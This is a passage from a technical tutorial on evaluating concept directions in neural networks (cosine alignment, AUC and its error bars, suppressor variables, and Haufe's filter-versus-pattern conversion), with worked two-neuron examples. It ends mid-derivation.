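Most researchers have no paired inputs, but they can learn a direction several times and see how much it changes. On a melanoma task, Nicolson and colleagues trained 30 directions per concept, each with a different random selection of counterexamples. They compare a concept's similarity to other concepts with the average cosine among its own directions.

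Wenkmann and Garreau analyzed this variability when the examples of the concept stay fixed and only the N random counterexamples are redrawn. They proved that, under some technical conditions, the total variance of the learned vector (the sum of the variances of its entries) falls in proportion to 1/N for logistic regression and support vector machines. For the difference of means, the 1/N rate follows directly because the variance is exactly tr(Σ)/N, where Σ here is the covariance of the counterexamples.

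Their experiments cover image, text, tabular and image–text models, and they conclude that the 1/N rule holds approximately in all of them, though their fitted curves vary. Under a pure 1/N law, variance would fall by 97% between 10 and 300 counterexamples. In one layer of ResNet-50, an image network, the fitted curves imply a fall of 95% for the difference of means, 86% for logistic regression and only 37% for the support vector machine. One possible reason is that the standard software trains the support vector machine by a randomised procedure, and adding counterexamples does not remove that randomness. Pahde and colleagues also saw support vector machine directions change with the random seed in two-dimensional toy data, while the difference of means barely changed.

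Low variance over these refits is weaker evidence than it looks. As N grows, the directions converge, but they converge on whatever the fixed concept examples happen to imply. In the example with 50 stamped photographs, the variance over refits would go to zero while the expected cosine with the true direction stayed at 0.58. A fairer test redraws both groups. One way is to split all the examples into two halves, learn a direction from each, and compute the cosine r between the two. If the errors of the halves are independent, the direction learned from all the data has a cosine of about

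$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

with the direction the method would find given unlimited data. For r = 0.6 this is 0.87, so two half-sample directions can look rather different while the full-sample direction is decent.

Even this check detects only sampling error. It misses a tilt that is the same in every refit, and it misses peculiarities of the image collection. *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models* compares directions learned from real photographs with those learned from AI-generated pictures of the same concept. For "taxi sign", the real photographs scored 0.93 on a measure of homogeneity, but the cosine between the real and generated directions ranged from 0.46 to 0.67, depending on the image generator. For "newspaper", the real photographs were less homogeneous (0.89), but two of the generators gave cosines of 0.80 and 0.83.

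Comparing refits one direction at a time also exaggerates their disagreement when a classifier uses several directions, because many sets of directions can add up to the same decision. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, trained classifiers to recognise AI-generated images from the activations of CLIP, a model that links images and text. When they split the classifier into eight directions, the individual directions changed with the random starting point of training, while the single overall direction that determined the decision was more reliable.

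### Reading the number

An averaged score is roughly a product of three factors, if the paired differences have similar lengths and the sampling error spreads over many dimensions:

$$\bar a \approx R \times s \times \cos\theta$$

Here s is the cosine between the learned direction and the one the same method would find with unlimited data, and θ is the angle by which that ideal result still misses the truth. R comes from the pairs and s from splitting the data, so we can solve for θ. With invented figures, a score of 0.6 could arise in any of these ways:

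| Situation | R | s | cos θ | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pairs disagree with each other | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 9° |
| Too few examples | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 14° |
| The method tilts systematically | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 50° |

In the top row, the learned direction is about as good as any single direction can be, so switching to another method would gain almost nothing. In the middle row, the remedy is more data. The method itself is the problem only in the bottom row. R matters less when comparing two methods on the same pairs, because it is the same for both. A method that scores 0.6 has twice the cosine with ū of one that scores 0.3, whatever the ceiling is. Comparing 0.6 in one layer with 0.3 in another is riskier, because the ceiling may differ as well as the quality of the direction. Rescaling the neurons also changes the cosine, so the two layers may not have comparable units.

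Cosine alignment doesn't measure length. An engineer who has a direction with a cosine of 1 still doesn't know how far to move an activation to imitate a stamp, and moving it ten times too far can push it well outside the activations the network normally produces. The averaged score also ignores the lengths of the paired differences, so a photograph where the stamp shifts the activation by 0.01 counts as much as one where it shifts it by 10. If the stamp has no effect on the activation, δᵢ is zero and its cosine is undefined. Leaving such photographs out of the average makes the direction look more widely applicable than it is.

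Cosine alignment also doesn't measure the offset, which is the threshold along the direction that separates unstamped photographs from stamped ones. Even with a perfect cosine, a researcher needs this threshold to decide whether a particular photograph has a stamp.

Curvature is harder to deal with because it can make the ceiling misleading. Some language models represent the days of the week on a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the paired differences for "one day later" form the sides of a regular heptagon and sum to zero. R is then 0, and every direction gets an averaged score of 0, even though the model represents the days in an orderly way.

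## What does a high AUC show, and what can it hide?

Researchers need only labels to compute AUC, so they can use it even for concepts they can't add to a photograph, such as "malignant". But a high AUC doesn't show which features of the inputs the direction responds to.

### A score built from ranks

A detector flags every photograph whose score h·a(x) exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the stamped photographs but also flags more of the unstamped ones. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of stamped photographs caught against the share of unstamped ones flagged, for every possible threshold, and AUC is the area under it. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed that this area equals the value that counting pairs gives, so ranks are enough to compute it. Sort all the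 scores, number them from the lowest up, and let R⁺ be the sum of the ranks of the inputs with the concept:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{R^+ - n^+(n^++1)/2}{n^+\,n^-}$$

In the two-neuron example, the scores along the difference of means are 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 16. The stamped photographs have ranks 2, 4 and 6, so the AUC is (12 − 6)/9 ≈ 0.67, the same value we got by counting pairs.

The formula has no threshold, and multiplying every score by a positive number doesn't change their ranks, so a researcher can compare a long vector with a short one without rescaling either. But because AUC doesn't test the threshold, a classifier with a badly chosen b can label every photograph unstamped and still have an AUC of 1.

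A direction can carry information about the concept even when its AUC is 0.5. If the stamp pushed half the stamped photographs' scores far up and the other half far down, the AUC could be 0.5 even though their extreme scores made them easy to recognise. For the same reason, Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that the standard rank test tests only whether the AUC is 0.5, although textbooks present it as a test of whether the two groups have the same distribution.

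### The standard error

Pahde and colleagues use the link with the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney rank statistic to put error bars on their AUC values. For an AUC of A, the squared standard error is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n^+-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n^--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n^+\,n^-}$$

Here Q₁ is the probability that two random stamped photographs both outscore the same unstamped one, and Q₂ is the probability that one stamped photograph outscores two random unstamped ones. Hanley and McNeil's approximations are Q₁ ≈ A/(2 − A) and Q₂ ≈ 2A²/(1 + A), so we can compute the error from just the AUC and the class sizes.

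With 100 photographs in each class, an AUC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.023. The standard error would be 0.003 if the 10,000 pairs were independent, but each photograph appears in 100 of them. With 20 stamped and 10,000 unstamped photographs, there are twenty times as many pairs, but the standard error doubles to 0.046 because there are so few stamped photographs. In *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, Cortes and Mohri (2004) derive confidence intervals without assuming a distribution for the scores, using only simple quantities such as the error rate and the class sizes.

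Two directions tested on the same photographs have correlated errors, since a hard photograph tends to be hard for both. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) accounts for this correlation. Suppose two AUCs differ by 0.04, each has a standard error of 0.023, and their correlation is 0.8. The difference is then 2.7 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.2 if the correlation is ignored.

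The formula also assumes that the photographs are independent. If the test set contains each photograph both with and without the stamp, a bright photograph can raise the scores of both versions. One increase raises the AUC and the other lowers it, so they partly cancel, and the formula overstates the error. Resampling whole photographs, with both versions kept together, avoids this problem.

### The Gaussian formula and saturation

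If the scores in each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, AUC depends on a single number, the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$s = \frac{h\cdot(\mu^+-\mu^-)}{\sqrt{h^{\top}\Sigma\,h}}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

The numerator is the distance between the class means along h, the denominator is the within-class standard deviation along h, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The √2 appears because AUC compares the scores of two random inputs, one from each class. The variances of the two scores add, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times that of one score.

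| Signal-to-noise ratio s | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.638 |
| 1 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.921 |
| 3 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.9998 |

Raising the separation s from 1 to 2 adds 0.16 to the AUC, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.002, which is too little to detect with a test set of a few hundred photographs. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) give the formula relating s to AUC for balanced classes and find that real scores from language models are close to Gaussian within each class. In all their language-model datasets, the best direction has an s above 20. A direction with a quarter of that separation would still have an AUC of at least 0.9998.

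For this reason, Braun prefers to report the signal-to-noise ratio itself, calling it the discriminability index, or d′. It keeps growing as two groups of scores move apart, even after they no longer overlap and the AUC has reached 1.

### Comparing a photograph with its own copy

Suppose that adding a concept raises every photograph's score by 1, and that the scores of photographs without it have a standard deviation of 3 because of lighting, skin tone and other differences. Each edited photograph then scores higher than its original. But s is only 1/3, so the AUC is Φ(0.236) ≈ 0.59. The AUC is this low because it usually compares a stamped photograph of one patient with an unstamped photograph of another, and patients typically differ by more than the effect of the stamp.

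The share of edited pairs in the right order is therefore a different quantity from AUC. With Gaussian scores of equal spread, and with ρ for the correlation between the two scores of a pair, that share is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

This equals the AUC when ρ = 0 and approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1. With s = 1/3 and ρ = 0.9, it is 0.77.

A pair is in the right order when h·a(x⁺) exceeds h·a(x⁻), so h·δ is positive, where δ is the paired difference a(x⁺) − a(x⁻). The share of correctly ordered pairs is therefore the share of paired differences that have a positive cosine with h. Any direction less than 90 degrees from a paired difference orders that pair correctly, so a perfect result on edited pairs is weak evidence of alignment. It is also weak evidence that h can detect the concept in a new photograph, because a new photograph has no edited copy to compare it with.

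The example also shows that a good direction can have a low AUC. A direction could match the effect of the stamp perfectly and still have an AUC of 0.59 because everything else in the photographs varies so much.

### Different directions, the same AUC

When a concept is easy to detect, very different directions can all have an AUC near 1. Suppose the activations vary equally in all directions within each class, and the direction between the class means has s = 10. Along a direction at an angle θ to it, the distance between the means shrinks by a factor of cos θ while the spread stays the same, so s = 10 cos θ. At 60 degrees, s is 5 and the AUC is 0.9998. Two such directions on opposite sides of the true one both have this AUC, even though they are 120 degrees apart and their cosine with each other is −0.5.

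Perfect separation of the training examples is even weaker evidence. A flat boundary can separate any 100 points in general position in a space of 99 or more dimensions, however they are labelled. For each of 148 concepts, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (*Probing the Probes*, 2025) trained logistic regression on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it, and it classified every training image correctly. With perfect separation and no penalty on large weights, the weights can grow without limit, and the direction they approach depends on the optimiser. Two common optimisers gave clearly different weights.

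### Easy negatives and rare concepts

The AUC depends on which inputs a researcher chooses as negatives (examples without the concept). If there are several kinds of negative, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs against each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a band-aid direction has an AUC of 0.99 against clean skin and 0.60 against rulers and pen marks. If 95% of the negatives are clean skin, the overall AUC is 0.97, which hides how poorly the direction separates band-aids from rulers and pen marks. Many researchers learn concept directions using random counterexamples, which tend to be easy to tell apart from examples of the concept, as clean skin is here.

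AUC also doesn't depend on how common the concept is, which helps when comparing datasets but can mislead anyone who plans to use the detector. For example, if the scores are Gaussian with equal spread and the AUC is 0.95, a threshold that catches 80% of the stamped photographs also flags 6.9% of the unstamped ones. If half of all photographs have a stamp, 92% of those flagged are correct. If only 10 in 10,000 have one, the AUC is still 0.95, but the detector catches 8 of them and raises about 690 false alarms, so only about 1% of the flagged photographs have a stamp.

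### Detecting something else

A direction can also achieve a high AUC by detecting a different feature that tends to occur with the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the concept's own features are enough for 100% accuracy.

Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, as a support vector machine does. Suppose one neuron responds only to the stamp and a second only to signs of melanoma. Two stamped photographs have activations (1, 1) and (4, −1), and two unstamped ones have (−1, −1) and (−4, 1). The first neuron separates them perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but its margin is only 1. The weights (1, 1) increase the margin to 1.41, because the sign of the second neuron's activation matches the label for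 the two photographs nearest the boundary. The support vector machine therefore learns (1, 1), which also has an AUC of 1 but a cosine of only 0.71 with the stamp's effect.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a probe can appear to find a concept that the network does not represent. They trained language models to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using only examples without negation words such as "never", so that the models had no reason to represent negation for this task. They then trained probes to detect negation. The probes' accuracy was about 50% when negation and contradiction were unrelated in their training data, and it rose as the two coincided more often, apparently because the probes were detecting contradiction. When the team used probes to remove the negation concept from a model that did not rely on it, the model's accuracy at judging contradiction fell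 to chance at every correlation above zero that they tried.

### Probing the Probes

Researchers still use test accuracy to measure a direction's quality. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), whose *LG-CAV* method learns concept directions with the help of text descriptions, use it to estimate whether a direction "faithfully represents" its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues set out to show how misleading accuracy can be, using ResNet50 and object concepts such as "horse" and "car" from the Broden collection. They measured accuracy rather than AUC, on balanced test sets where chance is 50%.

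They first trained an ordinary probe for a concept. They then collected images without the concept that this probe wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary negatives. For the concept "horse", for example, the second probe's training data included no horses labelled as horses. On real images of the concepts, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. If the scores were Gaussian with the threshold halfway between the classes, these accuracies would correspond to AUCs of about 0.82 and 0.89.

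The two probes for a concept had an average cosine of 0.62. Sinks and toilets often appear together, and their directions had a cosine of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations, meaning features that predict the concept but aren't necessary for it.

The accuracy result is stronger evidence for this than the cosine. The procedure trains both probes against the same negatives, which makes their directions similar even if they share no feature. If two differences of means contained only sampling error, sharing a negative set as large as each positive set would give them a cosine of 0.5. Choosing images that the ordinary probe accepts makes the directions even more similar. The false positives may also contain features that partly belong to the concept. For example, a dog probe accepts other animals, and fur is a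 less spurious sign of a dog than a road is of a car.

To see what a probe responds to, the team split its score over the positions of the layer's grid. With height H, width W, channels c, weights v and activations z, the contribution of position (i, j) is

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_{c} v_{c,i,j}\,z_{c,i,j}$$

The contributions add up exactly to the classifier's score. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image and keeping only the positive values gives a map of the regions that count as evidence for the concept. For "car", the ordinary probe's maps highlighted wheels and road. For "building", they often highlighted an upper corner of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. This had not been easy to see with other visualisation methods.

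The team proposes three kinds of measurement to use alongside accuracy:

- Hard accuracy is the accuracy after replacing the background of the test images with random scenes that lack the concept.
- The segmentation score is the share of the map's positive contributions that fall inside the object's outline.
- Augmentation robustness is 1 minus the average absolute cosine between the direction and the change in activation when the image is flipped, turned grey, made noisy or given a new background. None of these edits changes whether the object is there.

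Besides logistic regression and the difference of means, they tested probes trained to make the map match the object's outline. They also tried "pooled" versions of each, which use the same weight for a channel everywhere in the image. These are averages for 50 training images per class:

| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
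| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Logistic regression, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Difference of means, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Trained on outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Trained on outlines, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

Logistic regression's accuracy falls from 83% to 55% when the background changes, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The outline-trained probes have the lowest ordinary accuracy but the highest hard accuracy, so ranking methods by ordinary accuracy would put them last. Averaging the pooled logistic regression and outline directions kept ordinary accuracy at 84.8% and raised hard accuracy to 58.6%.

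The difference of means has the lowest hard accuracy and segmentation score in the table, which is a reason not to choose it for its cosine alignment alone. It includes every feature that differs on average between the two groups of images, so a direction for cars also includes roads, which appear more often in images with cars. More training data improved the classifiers but not the difference of means, because one image of a car without a road barely changes an average over a hundred car images.

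The new measurements also have weaknesses. An object pasted onto a random scene looks unnatural, and the network may recognise it less well whichever direction we use. Hard accuracy also depends on the threshold. If new backgrounds lower all the scores equally, accuracy falls even though their order is unchanged, so an AUC on the same images would help to interpret the drop. A segmentation score of 0.16 is hard to judge without knowing how much of the image the objects fill, and the probes trained on object outlines have an advantage because their training resembles the test.

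Augmentation robustness has a more serious problem, because a direction that represents nothing can score well on it. In a layer with 10,000 dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.008 with any fixed change, which gives it a robustness of 0.992, higher than five of the six methods in the table. The measure can show that a direction reacts to things it should ignore, but it needs to be read together with accuracy.

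The ordinary probes do seem to capture part of their concepts. For all the probing methods, a small step along the "dog" direction raised the network's prediction for dog breeds about 70% of the time and had little consistent effect on most other classes.

Computing AUC for other labels as well can help researchers find correlated features. In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) do this for networks trained to represent a list of concepts. They measure how well the representation of each concept predicts every other concept, then compare this with how well the true labels predict each other, since some concepts do occur together. If a timestamp direction predicts melanoma much better than the timestamp label does, the direction probably contains something besides the timestamp. This method works only for labelled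 features.

### When detection is the purpose

AUC is still a reasonable score for a detector. If a hospital wants to find photographs with band-aids for a person to check, it doesn't matter whether the direction matches the effect of adding a band-aid. Weights that cancel out the lighting improve the detector, and even a correlated feature helps as long as the correlation lasts. Choosing the direction with the higher cosine could make the detector miss more band-aids.

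The AUC should be measured on negatives that resemble those the detector will be used on. Some of the test photographs should also come from clinics that contributed nothing to training, because correlations in the training data may not hold there. Truth probes for language models often do worse on datasets only slightly different from the ones they were trained on. For a rare concept, the hospital also needs to know how many false alarms to expect at the threshold it will use.

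Separability also helps to predict which behaviours steering will work for. Across Braun's 36 datasets, behaviours were easier to steer when their two groups of activations were further apart along the difference of means, relative to their spread. But separability does not help to choose between two directions for the same behaviour. Marks and Tegmark's two truth directions in LLaMA-2-13B, for example, classified statements about equally well but differed greatly in how well they steered the model.

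## Why can the best-separating direction point away from the concept?

Activations vary for many reasons besides the concept, and a classifier detects the concept better if its weights cancel some of that variation. The best weights therefore depend on that other variation as well as on the concept, and they usually point in a different direction from the concept's effect on the activations.

### The direction that separates best

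Suppose a timestamp shifts activations by δ, and nothing else differs on average between stamped and unstamped photographs. The class means are then δ apart. Suppose also that both classes have the same within-class covariance Σ, a table with the variance of each neuron on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of neurons elsewhere. The signal-to-noise ratio along a direction h is

$$s(h) = \frac{h\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{h^{\top}\Sigma\,h}}$$

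To find the h that maximises it, we can switch to coordinates in which the activations vary equally in every direction. Let g = Σ^{1/2}h, where Σ^{1/2} is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. The denominator becomes the length of g, and the ratio becomes

$$s = \frac{g\cdot(\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta)}{\lVert g\rVert} = \lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta\rVert\,\cos(g,\ \Sigma^{-1/2}\delta)$$

This is largest when g points along Σ^{-1/2}δ. Switching back to the original coordinates gives

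$$h \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta, \qquad s_{\max}=\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

If the activations are Gaussian within each class, a higher s means a higher AUC, so no direction has a higher AUC than Σ⁻¹δ. This direction is the weight vector of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical method for separating two groups. Logistic regression without a penalty also converges to it as the number of examples grows.

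The stamp's effect is δ, and the best separator is Σ⁻¹δ. They point the same way only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying δ by Σ changes its length but not its direction. The score along δ is then uncorrelated with the activation in every direction perpendicular to δ, so those activations can't help remove noise from the score. Otherwise, the activation in some perpendicular direction is correlated with the noise in the score, and the best separator uses it to remove some of that noise.

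### A distractor that affects two neurons

Let the stamp raise the first of two neurons by 1, so δ = (1, 0). Both neurons also respond to brightness, which varies with a standard deviation of 1 along the direction r = (sin 45°, cos 45°) ≈ (0.71, 0.71). Each neuron has some noise of its own, with variance 0.05. Then

$$\Sigma = 0.05\,I + r r^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}0.55 & 0.50\\ 0.50 & 0.55\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.0525}\begin{pmatrix}0.55\\ -0.50\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.909\end{pmatrix}$$

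where I is the identity matrix. The second neuron gets a weight almost as large as the first, even though the stamp has no effect on it.

To see why, consider the weights (1, w₂). The choice of w₂ doesn't affect the distance between the class means, which stays at 1, but it does affect the variance within each class:

$$\text{variance} = 0.05\,(1+w_2^2) + \tfrac12(1+w_2)^2$$

The second term comes from brightness, and w₂ = −1 would remove it completely. But including the second neuron adds that neuron's own noise, which is the w₂² in the first term. The total variance is lowest at w₂ = −0.909, where a little of the variance from brightness remains.

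| Direction | Cosine with δ | Variance within a class | s | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.550 | 1.35 | 0.830 |
| Full subtraction, (1, −1) | 0.71 | 0.100 | 3.16 | 0.987 |
| Best separator, (1, −0.909) | 0.74 | 0.095 | 3.24 | 0.989 |

Subtracting the second neuron cancels most of the brightness, as in the earlier example with three photographs. This detects stamps well, but the resulting weights point 42 degrees away from the stamp's effect.

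Statisticians call a feature like the second neuron a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the label, so it has an AUC of 0.5 by itself, but it improves a classifier that also uses other features. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the best weights for any two neurons of which only the first responds to the label:

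$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

Here c is the correlation between the two neurons within a class, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. The formula does not include the size of the concept's effect. In the example, σ₁ = σ₂ and c = 0.50/0.55, which gives −0.909 again. If the second neuron varied less, it would need a larger weight to cancel the same distractor.

Removing or shuffling the second neuron to see whether it matters would not reveal the problem. Wilming and colleagues show that a suppressor scores as important on both tests whenever it correlates with the informative feature. The classifier does perform worse without the suppressor, but this doesn't mean that the concept affects the second neuron.

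### Filters and patterns

Concept research took the distinction between the two directions from neuroscience. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls a classifier's weights a "filter" and the signal's effect on each measurement channel a "pattern". Haufe and colleagues were concerned that researchers trained classifiers to distinguish two mental states from brain recordings, then took large weights as evidence that a brain region was involved. A surgeon who relied on those weights could cut the wrong tissue. The filter is the right tool for a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, because accurate detection matters more there.

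In one example, the classes differ only in the first of two channels, but LDA gives the channels weights of (1, 2). This weight vector has a cosine of only 0.45 with the difference between the classes. The second weight is positive because the noise pushes the two channels in opposite directions, so adding them cancels some of the noise.

A weight can even have the opposite sign from the concept's effect on that neuron. Suppose the stamp in the brightness example raised the two neurons by (2, 1), with the same Σ. The best weights would be proportional to (0.60, −0.45), so the second weight would be negative even though the stamp raises that neuron. The best separator as a whole is still always less than 90 degrees from δ, because δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is always positive and so the cosine between them is too.

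Haufe and colleagues also give a procedure for converting a filter w into a pattern:

1. Compute the score ŝ = w·a(x) for every input.
2. For each neuron, compute the covariance between its activation and the score.
3. Divide by the variance of the score.

In matrix form, with Σₓ for the covariance of all activations from both classes together, the pattern is

$$p = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)}$$

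Each entry of p is the average change in one neuron's activation when the score rises by 1. In the brightness example, with equally many stamped and unstamped photographs, Σₓ equals Σ with an extra 0.25 in the top left entry, which comes from the distance between the class means. Applying the formula to the best separator gives

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix}0.80 & 0.50\\ 0.50 & 0.55\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.909\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.345\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

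The variance of the score is also 0.345, so p = (1, 0), which is the stamp's effect.

The conversion works for any distractors that are unrelated to the label, because it recovers the difference of means. The LDA weights are proportional to Σₓ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), and multiplying by Σₓ undoes the inverse. Anyone with labels can therefore skip the classifier and subtract the means. The conversion is more useful for methods that extract a signal without labels, because the class means can't be computed without them.

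With a penalty on large weights, the converted pattern no longer exactly equals the difference of means. Ridge regression with penalty strength λ gives weights proportional to (Σₓ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻). As λ grows, these weights turn towards the difference of means, which in the example is the true direction (1, 0). But the converted pattern then approaches Σₓδ = (0.80, 0.50), which has a cosine of 0.85 with the true direction, so the conversion makes a good direction worse. This happens because the score along (1, 0) still contains brightness, and every neuron that responds to brightness correlates with that score. Haufe and colleagues warn that, in general, noise that remains in the score also appears in the pattern.

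They tested the conversion on simulated 64-channel recordings containing 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise. The signal and the distractor overlapped in one corner of the channel grid. Over 100 datasets of 1,000 samples, the weights of unpenalised logistic regression correlated at 0.44 with the true pattern. Two penalised versions did better, at 0.65 and 0.76. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The covariance of each channel with the label did equally well, as expected, since it is closely related to the difference of means.

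Real recordings allow a different kind of check, because physics limits what pattern a brain signal can produce on the scalp. Haufe and colleagues took a 59-electrode recording of a resting person from an earlier study and extracted the five strongest signals in one frequency band. A single electrical source in a model of the head reproduced the signals' patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but reproduced their filters with correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56. Neural networks have no comparable physical law, so researchers need paired inputs for this kind of check.

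### Rotating the distractor

Pahde and colleagues brought the argument to concept activation vectors with the same kind of two-dimensional example, but they let the distractor point along r = (sin τ, cos τ) for any angle τ. With noise of variance σ² in each neuron, the weight that minimises the variance is

$$w_2 = -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}$$

The values below are for σ² = 0.05. At 0° the distractor affects only the second neuron, and at 90° only the first.

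| τ | Best w₂ | Separator's cosine with δ | Separator's AUC | AUC along δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 30° | −0.54 | 0.88 | 0.997 | 0.902 |
| 45° | −0.91 | 0.74 | 0.989 | 0.830 |
| 60° | −1.44 | 0.57 | 0.955 | 0.785 |
| 75° | −2.14 | 0.42 | 0.854 | 0.762 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0.755 | 0.755 |

At 0°, brightness doesn't disturb the neuron that responds to the stamp, so there is nothing to subtract. At 90°, brightness disturbs that neuron most, but the second neuron doesn't respond to brightness at all and so can't be used to cancel it. In between, the second neuron responds less to brightness as τ grows, so it needs a larger weight to cancel the same disturbance. The difference of means stays at (1, 0) on average for every angle.

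Pahde and colleagues then prove that this affects the classifiers people use to learn concept directions. For logistic regression, they compare the true direction with tilted weights whose scores have the same average for each photograph but lower variance. Logistic regression maximises the log-likelihood, which is a concave function of the score. Shifting a score toward the wrong label therefore lowers the log-likelihood more than an equal shift toward the right label raises it. Because the tilted weights' scores vary less, their expected log-likelihood is higher than the true direction's.

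For a support vector machine, the margin depends on the lowest-scoring stamped photograph and the highest-scoring unstamped one. These two scores move closer together as the number of photographs grows, and faster when the variance is high, so with enough data the expected margin is larger along the tilted direction. This proof assumes that a boundary can separate the classes without errors. Gaussian samples in two dimensions break that assumption once they are large enough, but it is easy to satisfy in a layer with more neurons than training photographs.

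In the version with 1,024 dimensions, the difference of means kept a high cosine with the planted direction at every angle, but the rotated noise pulled the support vector machine away from it. The extra dimensions don't help the classifier because the rotated noise still disturbs the concept's dimension and another dimension together. However strong it is, an independent distractor confined to dimensions the concept doesn't use cannot tilt the best separator by itself, because δ remains an eigenvector of Σ.

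A tilted direction can also lead to wrong conclusions about what a network uses. Pahde and colleagues tested a classifier that is insensitive to the planted concept. The difference of means correctly gave a sensitivity of zero for every distractor angle. The support vector machine's direction gave a sensitivity that rose and fell with the angle, although neither the classifier nor the concept had changed.

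### How far apart the directions can be

In the table above, the lowest cosine is 0.42. How low it can go depends on κ, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of Σ to the smallest. These eigenvalues are the variances along the noisiest and the quietest direction. For any δ,

$$\cos(\delta,\ \Sigma^{-1}\delta) \;\ge\; \frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{1+\kappa}$$

and some δ reaches this bound. To construct one, use the noisiest and the quietest direction as axes, and set their variances to κ and 1. Let δ have the components √κ and 1, so that it points almost along the noisiest direction. Dividing each component by its variance gives Σ⁻¹δ = (1/√κ, 1), which points almost along the quietest one. The dot product is 2 and the lengths are √(κ + 1) and √((κ + 1)/κ), which gives the bound.

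| κ | Lowest possible cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0° |
| 10 | 0.57 | 55° |
| 100 | 0.20 | 79° |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 89° |

A κ of 10,000 means the standard deviation along the noisiest direction is 100 times that along the quietest. The best separator can then be almost perpendicular to the concept's effect. If a researcher used it for steering, nearly all the movement would be in directions the concept doesn't affect.

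The improvement in separation is modest in this worst case. The signal-to-noise ratio along Σ⁻¹δ is about √2 times the ratio along δ. If the true direction has s = 2, for example, its AUC is 0.921, and the best separator raises it to 0.977. The improvement is largest when δ lies halfway between the noisiest and the quietest direction, at 45 degrees to each. For κ = 10,000, the separator then has 50 times the signal-to-noise ratio of δ, but its cosine with δ is still 0.71. The gain in AUC is therefore a poor guide to how far the separator tilts away from δ.

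The bound is for the worst-case δ, so a concept whose effect lies outside the noisiest directions can have a much higher cosine in the same layer. κ is also hard to estimate from a few hundred examples, because the sample covariance has zero eigenvalues when there are fewer examples than neurons.

### When the difference of means is wrong

So far, the distractors have had the same average in both classes. Now suppose that the first neuron responds to the concept and the second to a correlated feature, each with an effect of 1. The correlated feature occurs in 80% of the inputs with the concept and 20% of those without it. The difference of means is

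$$d = \mu^+-\mu^- = (1,\ 0.8-0.2) = (1,\ 0.6)$$

Its cosine with the concept's effect, (1, 0), is 0.86, as it was for the beaks and tails of the synthetic birds, whose rates also differed by 0.6.

Let each neuron also have independent noise with variance 0.05. The concept is constant within a class, so it adds nothing to the within-class variance of the first neuron. The correlated feature is present in some members of each class and absent in others, which adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the variance of the second. This gives

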